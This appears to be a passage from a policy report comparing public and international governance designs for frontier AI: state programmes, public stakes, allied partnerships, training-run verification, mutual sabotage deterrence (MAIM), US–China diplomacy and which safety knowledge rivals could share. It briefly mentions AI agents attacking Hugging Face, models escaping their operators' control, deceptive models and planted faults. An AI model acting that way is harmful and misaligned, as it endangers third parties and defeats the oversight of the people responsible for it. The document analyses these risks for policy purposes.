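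They admit that such a large programme looks unrealistic while the government is trying to shrink, but argue that the administration can't achieve the AI dominance it wants without one. The White House may accept that argument, but safety would then be one aim among seven in a programme meant to win a race. Apollo was also a race, and in 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test after managers under deadline pressure had tolerated serious hazards. Because the programme was public, Congress could hold open hearings on the fire. Apollo stayed civilian partly because the armed forces had their own space programme, including secret spy satellites.

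Sebastien Laye's proposal in the Washington Examiner is modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme. The government would set targets, coordinate computing power, write tests for the new AI and protect companies from spies. Laye is "certain" that within a year this would produce an AI ten times as fast at AI research. He doesn't explain who would stop the programme if the result were dangerous, and the tests he describes are for recognising success.

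Warp Speed is also an odd model for anyone who wants civilian control. The health department ran it jointly with the Pentagon, an army general was its chief operating officer, and military staff handled much of the contracting. A separate regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, protected the public, and the United States has no such regulator for AI. In autumn 2020 the White House resisted the agency's plan to ask for about two months of safety data before authorising a vaccine. The agency published the requirement anyway, and the manufacturers followed it.

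In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author propose that the government build AI models itself as a "public option". Federal agencies would train general models that any business or charity could reuse, while companies would still make the chips and run the data centres. They argue that buying models from companies would not be enough, because the public would still have no control over how those models were trained. They accept that public models might be worse and arrive later, but think wider access would be worth it.

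Being behind the frontier matters less for safety researchers than for customers. In 2025, Swiss public universities released a language model, Apertus, along with details of its training data, which leading companies keep secret. A researcher who wants to trace a model's bad behaviour back to its training can do more with such a model than with a more capable closed one. But researchers can't use it to study dangers that appear only in the most capable systems. Developers also can't control who uses an open model, as the Chinese military's use of Llama showed.

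### Spreading control

Belfield describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The members would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot, and expand if that went well. Eventually chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. In his own judgement, this arrangement ranks above both a private project and a purely national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility.

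Washington may not want to share, but Belfield answers that allies have things it needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories, and could threaten to withdraw. He still expects the American government to make the final decisions, and his main example is a military programme, the F-35 fighter. The United States expelled Turkey from that programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences, even though Turkish companies made some of the parts. The 17 days in which Britain's testers lost access are another reason to doubt that allies could restrain an American project when it mattered.

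Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to companies and let people and governments worldwide, including rivals such as China, buy shares in them. A single country might own up to 20%. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. To make the promise credible, a company could put data centres in several countries, and foreign governments could hold digital keys, so that the computers would stop if too few of those governments kept approving the work.

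Bostrom argues that AI development by shareholder-owned companies would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has an equal share to 1 when one person has everything. Global share ownership has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity, would have one of about 0.96. The comparison leaves out the loss to Americans without savings, who would have a vote in a state project but no shares in a company.

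A harder problem is that the host government could break its commitments once AI became vital to its security. Bostrom replies that powerful people who had invested would resist, and that rivals would feel less threatened by this plan than by an American Manhattan Project. Recent events support the sceptics. In 2026 the US government used export controls to block Anthropic's most capable models, and Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. Foreign shareholders would have had no say in that decision. The plan also does little for neglected safety research, because its appeal is that private investors provide the money.

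Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would own half of each of the largest AI companies and hold seats on their boards. This would make the state an investor in companies it is supposed to restrain. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered the government 5% of itself, worth about $42.6 billion. At that valuation, half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion, and a government with that much at stake might be slow to ban a profitable model. A defender could cite Norway, where the central bank manages the country's oil fund at some distance from ministers. But a more independent fund would give elected politicians less power to block dangerous decisions, which was the purpose of the board seats.

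### Whether the safeguards hold

Several of these designs depend on researchers being free to publish. Officials can withdraw permission to publish, as they did at CAISI. Grants to universities protect that freedom better, particularly if the funder has to decide on secrecy before the research begins. In 1985, President Reagan directed American agencies to leave basic university research unrestricted unless they classified it. The policy has mostly worked, though universities have complained about contracts that let agencies review papers before publication.

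In 1980, the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the American inventors of public-key cryptography, that it wouldn't fund part of his research because the NSA wanted to pay for it. Adleman objected because he feared that the NSA's money would come with secrecy. After newspapers reported the dispute, the foundation agreed to fund him. His funding stayed independent because he could speak publicly about the case, which a scientist with a security clearance on a classified project could not have done.

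Multi-year budgets protect research against slow neglect, but much less against a sudden change of policy. AISI got £240 million in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, so it can plan several years ahead, while CAISI has to wait for Congress to fund it every year. But in 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand grants it had already awarded, after the Trump administration changed its priorities. Researchers with several funders could survive such a cancellation more easily than those with one long grant.

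A separate regulator stayed independent in the case of the Covid-19 vaccines. But a regulator's independence depends on how easily a president can replace the people in charge. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had created to keep safety decisions separate from the promotion of nuclear power.

Military control is easiest to avoid when the public pays for open research by people outside government. It is much harder to avoid when a project trains frontier models, because these must be protected from foreign spies and the security agencies are best at protecting them. The table compares the designs on the five questions. For the seven proposals, it gives the likely result if they worked as their supporters hope.

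| Design | Who sets the agenda | Who may publish | Who may use the results | Security | Speed of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Ministers and its own staff | Its staff, except on sensitive findings | Developers, government, allies and readers of its research | Mixed: some open work, some with security agencies | Fairly fast, with several years' funding |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Programme director | Research teams | Anyone | Low, because the tools are open | Very fast |
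| Atomic Energy Commission, 1947–74 | Civilian commissioners, but the president on weapons | Nobody without approval, for most nuclear work | Armed forces, later also power companies | High | Fast for weapons, slow for reactor safety |
| Hammond's Manhattan Project | Civilian agency with the companies | Academics at open sites, few people at secret ones | Government and the companies | Very high for the riskiest models | Depends on Congress |
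| Apollo-style programme | Civilian officials | Most researchers | Public, companies and armed forces | Moderate | Slow to start |
| Warp Speed for AI | Government sets goals, companies choose methods | Government manages disclosure | Mainly the companies and government | High, with government help | Fast |
| Public option | Federal agencies | Agencies and outside researchers | Anyone | Low | Depends on Congress |
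| Allied partnership | US government, after consulting partners | Partners, with sensitive results removed | Member states and licensed companies | Very high | Slow, because states must agree |
| Open global investment | Company boards, within government rules | Companies decide | Customers, subject to export controls | Set by companies and the host government | Fast, but little for neglected research |
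| 50% public stake | Company boards with public members | Companies decide | Customers | Much as now | No new research money unless the fund provides it |

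## Can rival governments cooperate on AI safety?

American safety rules don't bind developers in China, and many people who build frontier models want governments to deal with this together. In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the time the blogger thezvi covered it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 had signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

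They wanted governments to be able to slow AI development later but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not ask for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said after his company's agents attacked Hugging Face that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Any chief executive who signed could slow their own company now, but would expect the others to overtake it.

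### What only governments can do

Competing companies that agree to delay their products may break competition law. They also can't send inspectors into a Chinese data centre or stop a shipment of chips at the border. Governments can change the law, sign treaties that provide for inspections, and control exports.

In an agreement to limit AI training, each side would need to check what the other's chips were doing. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, but they couldn't learn from either what kind of model the chips were training. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model but stops the developer from swapping the copy later. The inspectors then choose some intervals at random, and a computer that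 both sides trust repeats the training between one copy and the next. If the results match, the developer told the truth about those intervals. If a developer lied about 5% of all intervals, inspectors who checked 60 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

This method can't detect training on chips that the inspectors don't know about, so governments would also have to track chips from the factory onward. Both sides would have to trust the computer that repeats the training.

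Military ownership makes inspection harder. Repeating part of a model's training requires the original data, which for a military model might include intercepted messages or weapon designs. Inspectors would most want to know how capable the model is and what its developers trained it to do, which is the information a military would most want to keep from an enemy. China's policy of military-civil fusion also gives American officials a reason to demand access to civilian sites.

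Arms control treaties have dealt with similar problems. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Nobody has yet built a reliable equivalent for a classified training run.

### Mutual sabotage

States that can't inspect each other's AI projects might attack them instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite sabotage. If the project succeeded, the United States might dominate China completely, perhaps by making China's nuclear weapons useless. If the Americans lost control of their AI, it would endanger China too. China would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished,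 and the data centres would be too big to hide.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the same fear could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). Each state holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage it. A rival might begin with covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Their main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without people.

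The name echoes mutual assured destruction, which works differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

*V\** is the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile, *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage if it doesn't, and *I* is what the attacker loses just by trying. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. If the chance is 10%, the prize has to exceed 910, so a country that can reliably hit back is fairly safe.

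In a race to AGI, a state that waits gets almost nothing if its rival succeeds and still suffers the disaster if the rival loses control of its AI. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore does much less to make either side wait. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states have to deter each other by threatening sabotage that would probably make the attempt fail, instead of threatening retaliation as they do with nuclear weapons.

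In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM has no trigger as easy to recognise as a nuclear attack. They also doubt that states could reliably retaliate or identify their attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM needs neither, because a state would sabotage a project as soon as the project looked threatening. They add that vague red lines can deter. For example, nobody knows exactly how severe a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

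They are right about retaliation, but the power grid is a poor comparison because everyone notices a blackout, while a company could automate its research a little more each month without crossing an obvious line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes this point and finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspection rights, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

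MIRI also doubts that sabotage would achieve much. If a model is damaged, its developers can restore a saved copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

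Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push a determined rival towards slower, less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. That is plausible, but it is a more modest aim than preventing a bid for superintelligence.

MAIM also conflicts with good security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) explains that projects would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. A company or government that reached RAND's highest security level would prevent the quieter kinds of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states would then have to rely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That example isn't encouraging, since by November 2026 Trump was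 discussing how to end a war with Iran.

The strongest argument from defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that states will have reasons to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, so it would be better to discuss limits in advance. MIRI agrees about the incentives but wants earlier red lines, such as limits on advanced chip factories or on how much computing power a country gathers in one place. Those limits would be easier to monitor but would delay some of AI's benefits.

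### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Actual diplomacy is far more limited. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official summary, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes each in about a sentence. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the two governments had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what they would tell each other.

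In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that the two countries could use the channel if, for example, an AI agent broke into websites in either one. Both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably employ technical staff to handle the reports. Even a modest channel could be valuable. If an American company's agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war, provided Beijing believed it.

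On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the United States and China to discuss testing advanced models before release and preserving human control. He did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to a "major military operation", which would exclude most uses of a single drone. Xi's public remarks were broader,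 calling for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

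Trump has repeatedly rejected joint control of AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also said he and Xi would work on "reasonable regulations". Both governments might accept rules against accidents, but Trump's other remarks suggest that he would refuse any that slowed American companies. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

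China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Xi promoted in 2025. *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* (Dawn) reports that the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

The main international network of government AI institutes doesn't include China. Its ten founding members, among them the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They compare methods and run joint tests. In 2025 they tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Members don't have to share unreleased models, and the US government's 17-day interruption of AISI's access showed how little a friendly government can rely on such access. Belfield's proposed partnership of allies would involve much closer cooperation,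 but it would also exclude China, the main rival.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. American experts had concluded that inspection alone wouldn't work, because many of the same materials and plants could be used to produce either electricity or bombs. AI poses a similar problem because one general model can be used for both civilian and military work.

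The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The American plan would have required Soviet leaders to open their country to inspectors, who would have found a secret Soviet bomb project, while the United States still had the only nuclear weapons. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to disarm before they could check anything. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The UN's atomic energy commission approved his plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

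An agreement to freeze AI development would face the same dispute over timing. Trump says America leads by at least a year, so China might see a freeze as a way to make that lead permanent. But neither country has a monopoly on AI like the one the United States had on nuclear weapons in 1946, so each would give up something similar.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, when both had large arsenals and could count each other's launchers by satellite without letting inspectors in. An agreement on AI would be harder to verify, because satellites can't show what developers are training in a data centre.

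### Which safety knowledge could rivals share?

Rivals can also help each other avoid accidents without agreeing to stop anything. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. The United States disclosed the principle, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt it, but kept the designs secret. A lock on a Soviet warhead protected Americans from a rogue Soviet officer without making the warhead more powerful.

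But in the 1990s the Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China because it might reveal too much about American weapons.

Some kinds of AI safety research are riskier to do with a rival than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, considers whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. Verification methods and shared protocols, such as agreed testing procedures, looked suitable. Both sides need to trust a verification method before they can use it, so they have a good reason to develop it together.

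Alignment research is harder to share. A method that stops a Chinese model from escaping its operators' control would make Americans safer from an accident, but it might also give the Chinese army a weapon it can control more reliably. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have failed a strict test that sharing be harmless, because it made models more useful as well as safer. The 2026 results from TrojAI, the American programme on planted faults, pose a similar but smaller problem. They help buyers check a model but also show saboteurs which faults are hard to detect.

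| Knowledge | What the country sharing it gains | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify an agreement | Confidence that the other side is complying | Details of chips and data centres |
| Accident reports | Fewer repeats, less chance of a mistaken war | Hints about secret capabilities |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Earlier warnings from abroad | A guide to which attacks work |
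| Protection for model weights | Fewer thefts by criminals | Better protection from foreign spies |
| Alignment methods | Less chance that a foreign AI escapes control | More useful civilian and military systems |

Governments can reduce some of these risks by sharing less detail, as the United States did with its nuclear locks. They could describe the kind of accident a test should catch without sharing the test questions, or report that a training method had produced a deceptive model without explaining the rest of the training. Civilian researchers can often publish this much already, but staff on a classified project would need official permission, even to warn a rival about a mistake it was about to repeat.
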